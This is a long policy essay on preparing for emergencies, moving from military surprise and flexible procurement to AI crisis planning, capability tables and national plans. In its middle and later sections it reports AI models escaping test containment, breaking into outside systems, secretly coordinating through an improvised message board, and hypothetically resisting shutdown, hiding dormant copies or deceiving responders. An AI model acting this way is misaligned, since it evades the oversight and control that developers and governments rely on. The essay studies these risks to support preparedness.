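Armies sometimes have only days to respond to a surprise. On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose leaders had misread mounting evidence that an attack was coming. Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal with the Sagger, a Soviet anti-tank missile that its operator steered through a wire. Each of the five attacking divisions had 72 men with Saggers and 535 with rocket-propelled grenades, according to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare. The Egyptians had taken missiles from units in the rear to arm this many men.

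The Israelis knew about the Sagger anti-tank missile, so it was a listed threat, but it differed from the plan in important ways. After their victory in 1967, they had put much of their money into tanks and aircraft. Tanks that charged the Egyptian positions without enough infantry or artillery suffered heavy losses in the first days. According to Modern War Institute's *Reconstitution Under Fire*, Egypt's anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles decisively defeated Israeli armour and air power in that phase.

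Tank crews then found a weakness in the missile. A Sagger took around 25 seconds to fly its full range of three kilometres, and the operator had to guide it all the way. Crews learned to watch for launches and warn one another. The threatened tank would turn sharply while it and others fired at where the missile had come from. Weapons and Warfare explains that this fire was meant to kill the exposed operator, or at least spoil his concentration. Commanders later added more infantry and artillery to keep the missile teams under fire. On the night of 15 October, Israeli troops began crossing the canal themselves, and later destroyed anti-aircraft missile sites on the far bank.

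A CIA (1975) assessment found that the missiles were new and dangerous, but that suitable tactics could counter them. It credited the Israelis' training and flexibility for the quick recovery of their small units. Enemy tanks accounted for at least 75% of the Israeli tanks destroyed in the war, leaving at most 25% for missiles and all other weapons. This figure covers both fronts and the whole war, so losses to missiles could still have been very heavy in the first days in Sinai. The figure also doesn't measure how many tanks the new tactics saved.

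Planning against a named enemy served Egypt very well in the battle it had prepared for in 1973, but much less well in the next one. Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* describes how the Egyptians changed their forces and tactics after their defeat in 1967. They prepared for one opponent and one operation, crossing the Suez Canal under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles, and the crossing succeeded. On 14 October, partly to relieve pressure on Syria, they attacked beyond that protection and lost more than 200 tanks in a day. The CIA judged that Arab troops fought well in defence but were badly trained and led in attack.

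### Why some armies recover quickly

Meir Finkel, an Israeli colonel who directed his army's department for ground-forces doctrine, compares seven cases of battlefield surprise in his book *On Flexibility* (2011). Raphael Marcus explains in his 2014 review, also titled *On Flexibility*, that Finkel grades the cases on four levels. In a complete recovery, the army overcomes the surprise and devises a response that challenges the enemy in turn. The second level is neutralising the damage, the third is only reducing it, and the fourth is failing to do even that.

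Finkel counts four cases as successes. They include Israel's response to the Sagger, and Germany's responses in the Second World War to the Soviet T-34 tank and to the metal strips that British bombers dropped to confuse radar. The three failures are Britain's slow adjustment to German armoured warfare, France's collapse in 1940, and the Soviet campaign against guerrillas in Afghanistan.

Finkel credits four kinds of flexibility. An army's doctrine should allow for more than one way of fighting, and it should have a variety of units and weapons that commanders can recombine. Commanders need the freedom and the habit of thinking for themselves, and the army needs a way to spread lessons quickly between units. In 1973 the Israelis had little variety in their weapons, and Finkel gives most of the credit to their informal culture and the initiative of individual units. The Soviets in Afghanistan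 had a rigid doctrine and a strict hierarchy, which kept soldiers from acting on what they learned.

This agrees with the boat evacuation of Manhattan, where the people closest to the problem also had permission to act. But Finkel's evidence is not strong enough to show which qualities matter most. He knew how each case ended before he examined it, which makes it easy to judge an army flexible or rigid to match its result. To avoid this, someone would have to rate armies before a war and then see which coped. All four successes also come from two countries, Germany and Israel, so the effect of flexibility is hard to separate from that of training, officers or anything else their armies did well.

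Time and resources differed too. The Sinai desert let Israel lose ground without losing its cities, and the United States flew in weapons during the war. France fell in six weeks in 1940, with the German army already deep inside the country. Britain was also slow to adapt, but the English Channel helped it survive long enough to improve. Germany adapted well to the T-34 and still lost the war, so recovering from a surprise does not guarantee victory. Marcus would have liked more cases of guerrilla war, where an army may take years to realise that its methods are failing, whereas an Israeli tank crew knew within a minute whether its new tactic had worked.

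The wars in Kuwait, Afghanistan and Iraq are also not a fair sample, because people remember them for being surprising or going badly. Many plans were probably adequate for smaller operations that people no longer discuss, and some may have prevented a war. These wars show how preparation can fail, but planners can't use them to estimate how often each approach succeeds.

### Buying for needs nobody can predict

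Finkel is mainly concerned with armies already at war. In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, asks what a defence ministry should buy before a war if it expects its predictions to be wrong. Some of his ten propositions describe the problem, including the Pentagon's especially deep attachment to prediction (summarised in Time's *Pentagon’s Poorly-Performing Prediction Predilection*). Danzig wants officials to improve their forecasts and also prepare for those forecasts to fail.

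Danzig's practical advice is mostly about time. A ministry that takes 15 years to develop an aircraft and flies it for 30 has to predict what war will be like up to 45 years ahead. If it develops equipment faster or delays some decisions, it doesn't have to predict as far ahead, and its predictions are safer. Danzig also recommends production lines that can change quickly, equipment that can do many jobs, more equipment built for a short service life, and competing designs, so that not everything depends on one prediction.

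The B-52 has been useful for some seventy years because it is a large aircraft that can carry almost any new weapon. The MRAP, by contrast, was a heavy vehicle built to protect soldiers from roadside bombs. It did so when it was needed, so the money was not necessarily wasted, even though the Pentagon scrapped or gave away thousands of MRAPs as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down. The bigger mistake was probably the delay in ordering them, because roadside bombs had been killing troops since 2003 and the mass purchase did not begin until 2007.

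Danzig's approach has drawbacks. Equipment with many uses may do each job less well than a specialised design, and a factory that can expand quickly has to keep spare machines and workers when demand is low. Budget cutters tend to see this spare capacity as waste, as they do the reserves that Davis mentions.

Quick production also helps only if the war lasts long enough for the new equipment to arrive. The United States had five months to prepare after the invasion of Kuwait, and it took years to adapt in Iraq without any risk of losing its own territory. A Chinese attack on Taiwan might not allow such delays. CNAS warns that there would be no time to increase munitions production after such a war began, so the Pentagon must have large stocks and working production lines beforehand. To decide which missiles to stock, and how many, officials have to consider what targets they would face in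 the first three days, which requires a fairly specific scenario.

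## What would an AI emergency demand, and how much of it is common to all?

Nobody has yet had to manage an AI emergency on a national scale. Researchers therefore can't study past cases, as defence planners study past wars, or compare a hundred of them to see which demands recur, as Dynes and Quarantelli did with floods and explosions. They have to reason from scenarios and check their conclusions against a few recent incidents at AI companies.

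### Four kinds of AI emergency

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) covers four kinds of emergency that other researchers consider especially dangerous. One is loss of control. Another is a seizure of power, in which a leader, a company or a small group uses AI to take over a country. This might be possible because AI systems can do work that once needed thousands of soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. The other two are a biological attack prepared with AI's help and a cyberattack in which AI does much of the work of finding and exploiting weaknesses.

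Responders would face the same questions in each, but the likely answers differ a good deal.

| | Loss of control | Seizure of power | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices first? | The developer, a cloud company or a victim | Insiders, journalists or judges | Doctors and laboratories | Network operators and security firms |
| Who takes charge? | Often unsettled | Unsettled, and the usual leader may be the culprit | Health officials, with the police | The national cybersecurity agency |
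| Whom must they reach? | The developer, cloud companies, foreign governments | Courts, legislators, the armed forces, the developer's staff | Hospitals, drug makers, the developer | Operators of the affected systems, software suppliers, the developer |
| What must they stop? | Every running copy of the model | Unlawful orders, and the AI systems carrying them out | The disease, and any further attack | The intruder's access, and its spread to other systems |
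| Under which law? | Little that anyone wrote for the purpose | Constitutional law, if anyone can enforce it | Public-health and criminal law | Computer-crime and infrastructure law |

The biological attack is the most familiar of the four. Patients fall ill in the same way whether or not AI helped the attacker, and doctors can treat them without knowing. Responders need to find out which model the attacker used only to stop a second attack. A seizure of power is the least familiar, because emergency planners normally assume that the people in charge want the emergency to end.

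Even where the demands overlap, responders may need special knowledge to meet them. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine a company that lets a new model automate much of its own research. Some employees become alarmed but don't know whom to tell. They could ring their country's ordinary emergency number, but an operator who handles burglaries and house fires probably couldn't recognise what they were describing. The researchers wanted at least one hotline with staff who could recognise such a problem.

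### An unreleased model on rented computers

Suppose a developer's most capable model, which it has never released, is found running on computers that somebody rented from a cloud company. Mengesha and colleagues use a case like this to argue that officials can work out who would have to do what if it happened today, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Someone has to notice the emergency, and that could take weeks. The cloud company sees a customer who uses a lot of processors and pays the bill, as its best customers do. The developer has a better chance of noticing if it monitors what leaves its own network, but a recent incident is not encouraging. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, some of its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during an internal test of hacking ability, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research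 model OpenAI had kept for internal use did much of this.

The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) describes how OpenAI's staff had failed for weeks to notice that models were swapping notes on an improvised message board. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company also missed or failed to act on several signs that models were getting out of their test environments. OpenAI found out almost by accident that it was the source of the attack. According to a timeline in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials after an internal investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

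OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. So the company had the monitoring but wasn't using it where its most capable model was running. Other developers may have the same gap in monitoring, since staff often switch off safeguards in tests to see what a model can do without them.

The incident was milder than the imagined case in one important way, because the models were running in OpenAI's own test environment and the company could switch them off. The developer in the imagined case cannot do this, because the computers belong to someone else.

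Who takes charge depends on what people think has happened. If a foreign spy stole the model, the case belongs to the police or the counter-intelligence service. If an employee copied it for an unauthorised experiment, the developer may want to deal with it quietly. If the model copied itself, many governments would have to decide that day which agency was responsible. All three look much the same to the cloud company, and officials could spend the first several hours arguing about who should take charge.

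The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has tried to make the early judgement easier. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes seven indicators and a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. If the model had copied itself, the rented-computer case would show at least two of the indicators, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources. The scale fits the case less well, because its lower levels depend on whether a behaviour has appeared only in research or also in products that people use, and an escaped research model is neither a controlled experiment nor a product. The institute also ran two tabletop exercises with elements of such an incident, and found a "very real" gap in knowledge about its consequences.

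Whoever takes charge then has to reach people outside government. The developer's engineers are probably the only ones who can confirm which model it is and what it can do. Other cloud companies need a description of the model so they can look for more copies. Responders may also want AI tools that don't depend on the developer under investigation. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports that the company used GLM 5.2, an open model, to investigate the break-in to its systems.

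Stopping the known copy of a model may be as simple as closing an account. But if staff shut it down at once, they may lose the evidence of where else it went, and if they wait and watch, it has longer to spread. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates containment, which stops the incident from getting worse, from "threat neutralization", which removes the cause before anyone relaxes the containment. A model working against its pursuers might have left dormant copies on other machines that would restart the emergency once service returned to normal.

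The law is the hardest part to improvise. A cloud company can usually suspend a customer under its own contract, and a court can order the seizure of evidence, but ordering every cloud company in the country to search for a model and shut it down within hours would require broader authority. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) contrasts the strict rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses with the absence of similar rules to prevent AI agents from escaping. In June President Trump set up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). As described, the framework would not clearly cover a model its developer never meant to release. If the rented computers are abroad, another government also has to agree to act.

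A lead agency, contacts who answer at night and a working relationship with foreign counterparts would help in any of the four emergencies. Being able to identify the model, find its copies and compel a shutdown would help in some of them, but would not help a city with an epidemic.

### Building a table of scenarios and capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues, a small team at a British research programme, set out to do this for many scenarios at once. They want governments to apply capability-based planning to AI, but without repeating the American precedent, in which 12 of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks. They therefore decided beforehand which features of a scenario to vary. For each kind of emergency they chose three features with two values each, which gives eight combinations, and looked for a published scenario to fit each one, without considering how likely it was.

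| Emergency | Features the team varied |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Whether the AI capability is in few hands or many; whether the harm is tangible; whether AI has begun to improve itself |
| Seizure of power | Whether anyone intends the outcome; whether the actor has authority to use AI this way; whether the AI acts without human approval |
| Biological attack | Intention; authority; few hands or many |
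| Cyberattack | Intention; few hands or many; human approval |

This resembles the remedy for Britain's pandemic planning, where officials could have found the missing scenario by combining features they already knew. Four sets of eight would make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations are apparently empty. When several scenarios fitted a combination, the team tended to keep a more severe one.

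The researchers acknowledge that the choice of features still limits what the method can find. The six features leave out how fast the emergency unfolds and whether telephones and networks keep working, either of which could determine whether a response succeeds.

The team then defined a capability as an action that a government can take on a target, such as containing a deployed AI system or containing computing power. This produced 65 capabilities. They are vaguer than those in the chlorine example, where the city had to move 20,000 people in six hours. A government could not tell from the list how many data centres it must be able to reach to contain computing power, or how quickly.

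For each pair of capability and scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates. Does the scenario create a need for the capability? Would the response fail without it, because nothing can replace it? Could a competent government put it together during the emergency from generic capacity alone? The rater also scores effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. The scales are coarse because a few raters can agree on a rough order more reliably than on a precise score.

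These ratings for containing computing power in the rented-computer case are only an illustration. The need clearly exists. Effectiveness is high if the known copy is the only one, and partial if there are others. The capability is indispensable because nothing else stops a running copy. Side effects are small if the cloud company closes one account, but severe if it has to shut down a whole data centre that hospitals also use.

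To judge whether a government could improvise an action, the team divides each scenario into stages. A rater finds the last point before delay makes the action less effective or more harmful, and asks whether a government could have the action ready by then. If the model would need two days to spread to a second cloud company, the rater asks whether officials could arrange a shutdown in two days. The speed of a scenario therefore affects its ratings, even though the team did not vary speed systematically when choosing scenarios.

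Once the table is full, a government can apply whichever rule suits its aims, without rating anything again.

| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It is at least partly effective and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
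| Load-bearing | It is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human survival |

Each capability's rank then depends on the share of scenarios in which it counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coordination helps a little in eight scenarios out of ten but is never decisive, while containment is decisive in three and useless in the other seven. Neither has severe side effects. Coordination ranks higher under the no-regret rule, with 80% to containment's 30%, but containment ranks higher under the decisive-only rule, with 30% to coordination's 0%.

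### What the pilot found

The pilot produced a very similar result. Institutional mobilisation (getting the right parts of government to work on the crisis) and joint action with other countries led nearly every ranking. But when only decisive measures were counted, containing a deployed AI system came first, at 32% of scenarios, while institutional mobilisation counted as decisive in 4%. If there were 28 scenarios, those percentages correspond to nine scenarios and one.

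Mengesha and colleagues conclude that because most rules give nearly the same order, a government could start on the capabilities at the top before settling how much risk it would accept. This may be right, but the agreement is partly a result of how the rules were designed. The four rules that agreed all count capabilities that are only partly effective. The one rule with a stricter standard produced a different order. A government that wants to stop a crisis, rather than manage it a little better, therefore still has to choose between the rules.

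The pilot also roughly indicates how much the four emergencies have in common. Loss of control and seizure of power each called for all 13 of the capabilities that the team rated, cyberattacks for 11 and biological attacks for nine. The breakdown implies that eight of the 13 (62%) were useful in at least one scenario of every kind. That is less than the 80% of tasks that American officials thought common to their scenarios in 2005, but the two counts measure different things, and being useful in one scenario is a low bar.

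Biological attacks called for all but four of the capabilities. Those four were containment of computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. This makes sense, since switching off a model does not stop a virus that is already spreading. The team also says that only the most extreme scenarios require these four, so insurance against the worst would take only a short list of capabilities. This is less certain, because cyberattacks called for three of the four, and the team had not yet rated how severe its cyber scenarios were. Containing a deployed system was also decisive in about nine scenarios, although only seven counted as threats to human survival.

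Loss of control was the most demanding. Some of its scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, so a government missing any one of the 12 would fail. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, all of them would work only 28% of the time. At 99% each, the chance would be 89%. Improving one capability from poor to excellent hardly helps while others are still poor. In the city's budget, by contrast, every unit of generic capacity reduced the loss a little.

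The researchers found no indispensable capabilities for "Winning the AGI Race", a scenario in which power falls to whoever first builds a very capable AI. They suggest that either their list has a gap or the problem is not really an emergency. The second explanation seems likely for some seizures of power. If a company gains influence lawfully over several years, there may be no day when anyone could reasonably activate a plan.

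Governments could improvise less of the response to loss of control or seizure of power than to the more familiar biological attacks and cyberattacks. The share of needed capabilities that could not be put together in time was 62% for loss of control, 57% for seizure of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. This order would be expected, since countries already have epidemiologists and cybersecurity agencies. The caption to these figures does not make clear whether they are shares of the capabilities needed or of all the pairings in the table. If they are shares of all the pairings, the shares of needed capabilities would be higher.

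The evidence for all this is thin. The team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, using its own researchers as raters and at most two for each capability. They call the results preliminary and say they do not hold them strongly. Nobody has contained an escaped AI system at national scale, so a rating of how well that would work is an informed guess. The ratings also probably make improvisation look harder than it is, because the team rated each capability as if the steps that should come before it, such as detection, were missing. In a real emergency, some of those steps would have worked.

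A full table with 28 scenarios would have 1,820 pairings, each needing several raters, and the team found that expert time was the bottleneck. It tried using language models as raters but thinks someone must check them against human experts before relying on them. Even a complete table would show only what a government needs, so each country would still have to find out what it already has.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance, and check which relationships they have with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. They cite Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that responders to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry computer attack of 2017 and Covid-19 built such networks during the crisis, not before. Both steps require few resources and would be worth taking even if every rating in the pilot were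 wrong.

### The case for a resilient society

Some researchers think that lists of government capabilities are too narrow, and that the best preparation is a society that can absorb harm from AI whatever its source. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest early version of this argument. Most work on severe AI risks tries to control which systems companies build and who can use them. Bernardi and colleagues expect such controls to become less effective. They cite an estimate that training GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more people will be able to build dangerous systems, and some will leave out or remove the safeguards.

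They therefore ask what society can do once a dangerous capability is widely available. It can make harmful use harder, block the harm when someone tries, or limit the damage afterwards. Against an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, police might track down the attackers earlier, and grid operators might use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers do. To limit the damage, engineers might practise restarting the grid and hospitals might keep backup generators, which would help just as much after a storm.

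Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so aligning models with human wishes can be only one defence among many. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and want it to become central. They also think people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine how fast AI transforms society. If so, there may be time to build resilience while AI spreads.

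The neglect may be ending, at least in budgets. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Researchers are also only beginning to work out how to measure a society's resilience to AI, which is the aim of the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025).

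Much of what people call resilience is also specific to one threat. The safety report's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, protocols for responding to cyberattacks, and teaching people to judge AI-generated media. Each is sensible, but DNA screening is no use against a cyberattack. Planners who favor resilience still have to choose which threats to prepare for, unless they spend the money on things like generators, which are useful in many kinds of emergency.

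Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after experts understood them. They also acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some of the damage may be permanent. In their example of loss of control, companies and governments gradually hand important decisions to AI systems. Officials could deal with that by requiring human approval, auditing decisions or removing a harmful system from its role. These measures would do little about a model already running on someone else's computers.

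### How generic capacities could fail together

Kapoor and colleagues' argument about slow organisations is persuasive for something like the spread of AI through medicine, but it is less reassuring in an emergency, because the responders work in slow organisations too. An intrusion can proceed while responders may still be waiting for a ministry to change its procedures.

Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. For accidental ones, such as many AI systems interacting in a way that drains a market or a power grid, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Even a command centre with excellent staff adds little if the damage is complete before they can act. But a circuit breaker is a specific device, because engineers have to decide beforehand what it measures and what it switches off.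 It is hard to say how often an emergency would move too fast for people to respond. The OpenAI models were exploiting weaknesses for weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so anyone watching would have had plenty of time to respond.

An AI emergency might involve an opponent that adapts, whereas Quarantelli's evidence came mostly from hazards that do not react to the people fighting them. Gruetzemacher expects that an AI system that deliberately resists would work against each measure and use deception or persuasion on the people trying to remove it. It might also read public plans, which favours generic capacity, as it did in the six-unit city. But responders would coordinate through the same email, telephones and AI assistants that such a system might have entered, so they would need some way to confirm that an order came from the person it seemed to come from.

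Missing legal powers are a more ordinary weakness, and in principle the easiest to fix. The Coast Guard lieutenant in New York could bluff because little was at stake, but a cloud company ordered to cut off thousands of paying customers would ask its lawyers whether it had to comply. New reporting rules for developers in the European Union, California and New York don't solve this because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, a duty to report rests on the assumption that whoever receives the report can act on it.

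A law that lets officials order a rapid shutdown of data centres or networks is the obvious remedy, but it would also be very useful to a leader who was seizing control and wanted to silence critics and disable rivals' systems in the name of an AI emergency. Most generic capacities help in some emergencies and are useless in others, but this power could make one of the four much worse. Legislators could reduce the danger by requiring a judge's approval or letting orders expire after a few days, though the response would be somewhat slower. The pilot's rating of side effects can capture this kind of harm if raters consider the government itself as a possible source.

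An attacker may disable communications, as Hurricane Katrina did, and responders may also have to switch them off themselves. Gruetzemacher's measures become more drastic as an incident gets worse. Officials first isolate particular systems, then shut down networks and deny the AI computing power, and at the last level cut electricity and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. He acknowledges that a loss of power could directly affect life support for enormous numbers of people.

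Backups help less than they seem to when one event can disable them all. Suppose responders have a telephone network and a separate radio system, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, responders lose both only 1% of the time. If every failure comes from a power supply the two systems share, responders lose both 10% of the time, just as often as they would lose the telephones alone.

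AI is creating more of these shared dependencies. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard it. If hospitals, utilities and ambulance dispatchers all come to rely on one company's model, a fault in that model or a decision to shut it down could weaken several generic capacities at once. Officials who know this may hesitate to order a shutdown until it is too late.

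Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing for the shutdown as well as for the AI, by securing food, medicines and redundant power supplies. Leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown when one is needed if they know that people can get through a week without networks. This is probably the strongest argument for generic capacity in an AI emergency, because the same stocks would serve after an earthquake. Generic capacity does not cover the cases he calls impossible, in which no later response could regain control. Only measures taken beforehand can help in those cases, such as hardware that does not execute commands without a person's authorisation, and someone has to think of those measures in advance.

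Generic capacity also has to work when communications are down. Officials may have spent years getting to know the right people at five cloud companies, but they can't reach those people after ordering the network shut down unless somebody has set up another channel and checked that it doesn't run over the same cables.

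## How far do present AI emergency plans go?

Suppose the cloud company with the unreleased model on its rented computers calls the government. In most countries, the official who answers would have no plan for AI. A few governments have added AI to their all-hazards systems, usually loosely. The largest AI companies have more detailed documents, but most of the detail is about which models are too dangerous to release, and nobody meant to release this one. Hardly anyone has done what capability-based planners recommend, which is to state what they must be able to do in such an emergency and how fast.

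### China adds AI to an all-hazards system

China's written plans go furthest. In February 2025 its government issued a new National Emergency Response Plan, which lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as a risk to monitor and prevent. Two months later President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the country needed early warning and emergency response for AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI joined a system China had been building since the early 2000s for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics. Chinese law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases: prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery.

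The nearest thing to a hazard annex is a set of guidelines from September 2025. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote them for companies that offer generative AI services. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and suggest what to do in each phase.

On Monday, Chinese officials would have a chain of command and a common way to describe how serious the emergency was. But the guidelines might contain little that applies to this case, because an unreleased research model may not count as a service. Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security, not catastrophes. They propose measures for the response phase, such as having cloud companies cut off the hardware that a runaway model needs.

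In early 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. Chinese officials can clearly act fast towards organisations the state controls, but this was a mild test because users knew where the software was and could remove it.

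Countries with different severity scales could rate the same AI model's escape quite differently. The American warning scale that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose goes up to level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work and the harm is widespread, while China's scale has four levels. Officials using either scale would also struggle to rate an escape on the first day, when nobody yet knows how much harm the model has done.

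### Australia, Britain and the United States

In December 2025, Australia's government promised to handle AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. That framework gives each listed hazard a lead minister, a coordinating department and a national plan, but AI is not on the list. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) warns that officials would probably fall back on the cyber plan, which is poorly suited to an AI crisis.

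Australia defines a cyber incident as one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. An AI system that coaches somebody through making a biological weapon affects none of these. If a model copies itself and resists shutdown, the harm comes from its own behaviour, but cyber responders usually look for an intruder. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides published by America's standards agency, gives this some support by reporting that 95% of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. Those incidents came from press reports, and all predate today's AI agents.

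The argument fits the incidents of 2026 less well, because many were break-ins, which are cyber incidents by any definition. In June an OpenAI agent got round the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026). Australia's cyber staff would know how to secure a portal, but OpenAI could switch the agent off, and nobody told the Australian authorities about the incident until September. A working contact between OpenAI and the government would have helped more than a new definition.

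Many of the Australian analysts' proposals are of this kind. They want AI developers, data-centre operators and safety experts to meet the national crisis coordinators before an emergency. They also want officials to settle in advance who can authorise restricting a model or isolating a system, and to find out which essential services would stop as a result. An all-hazards plan could cover this with an annex and some new contact details, which would take little work to add. The analysts also want to bring large AI computing providers clearly under critical infrastructure law, which would take longer.

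Britain treats AI mainly as a long-term risk. In 2025 the government put it in the Chronic Risks Analysis, a survey of slow-building problems such as climate change. That suits AI's gradual effects on jobs or politics, but officials check the country's 23 response capabilities against the sudden risks in the classified National Security Risk Assessment. Outsiders can't tell whether that assessment includes a sudden AI emergency. If it doesn't, Britain has the same kind of gap it had before Covid-19, with AI in one document as a slow trend, cyberattacks in another, and no scenario for a model that spreads by itself within days.

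Britain does have the AI Security Institute, which tests the most capable models, so somebody in government could tell the official on the telephone what the rented model might be able to do. In August the institute also reported an incident of its own, in which a model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

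American preparations are mostly proposals and exercises. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, points out that no federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold, and that no federal agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents. That November, CNAS (2025) was still recommending basic steps such as stronger links between agencies, updated cyber playbooks and regular exercises with companies. No public federal plan for an AI emergency seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

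RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that rehearsed the first meeting such a plan would have to support. Participants played the president's senior security advisers and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main things they needed to know was who or what was behind the attack, because that affected how to deal with other countries. The official with the rented model has the same problem. An exercise like this is an inexpensive way to find a missing capability, but somebody in government then has to build it.

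### Why a duty to report does not create an ability to respond

Lawmakers have moved faster on reporting than on response. California's reporting law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Where | What the company must report | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
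| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | An incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

Ordinary reports under California's AI reporting law go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. This is sensible because the office has staff on duty at all hours and knows how to bring agencies together. But the law doesn't let the office order a developer to stop a model or require cloud companies to search for copies. The state can seek a fine of up to $1 million from a company that breaks the law, but a fine wouldn't stop the model during the emergency. The office could warn others, but it would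 then depend on whatever powers and equipment they already had.

A deadline also starts only when the company knows that something has happened. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching the records of its own tests of hacking ability on 23 July. By the next day it had found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest from April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth case, from January.

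Anthropic therefore took three days to tell the victims, but about three months to discover the oldest of the first three cases and about seven months to discover the fourth. Shortening California's limit from 15 days to New York's 72 hours would save at most 12 days, while better monitoring could save months.

Some of these incidents may not have been reportable anyway. California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and clear increases in the risk of a catastrophe, and nobody seems to have been hurt. OpenAI has since gone beyond the law with a voluntary scheme for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, which it launched in September with six reports (OpenAI, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*).

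Reports are still worth having. OpenAI published its own incident, which prompted Anthropic to search its records two days later and led directly to Anthropic's discovery. This worked because the disclosure was public and Anthropic had the records, the staff and the authority to act on it. A confidential report to a state office might not have reached Anthropic for a long time.

### Deciding things before the crisis

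Several research groups have proposed ways to speed up the first day of an emergency response. In a chapter published in March 2026, Chatham House recommends that governments keep draft agreements ready for a crisis. Its example is the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to phase out a group of refrigerant gases. American officials had a full draft years before countries were willing to agree. Chatham House wants AI agreements to have a fixed core and optional parts that governments can choose to suit the crisis.

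The refrigerant treaty is decent evidence that a draft speeds up negotiations once the politics change, but much weaker evidence about an emergency that lasts hours, because the amendment wasn't needed that quickly. Ready-made agreements would probably help most in the weeks after the first AI disaster, when frightened governments may be willing to sign them. Chatham House's proposal is a better model for the first day. It calls for allied teams of technical experts, based on those that already respond to disease outbreaks and computer attacks. National AI safety institutes could host these teams, since they already run joint tests and have agreements with AI companies.

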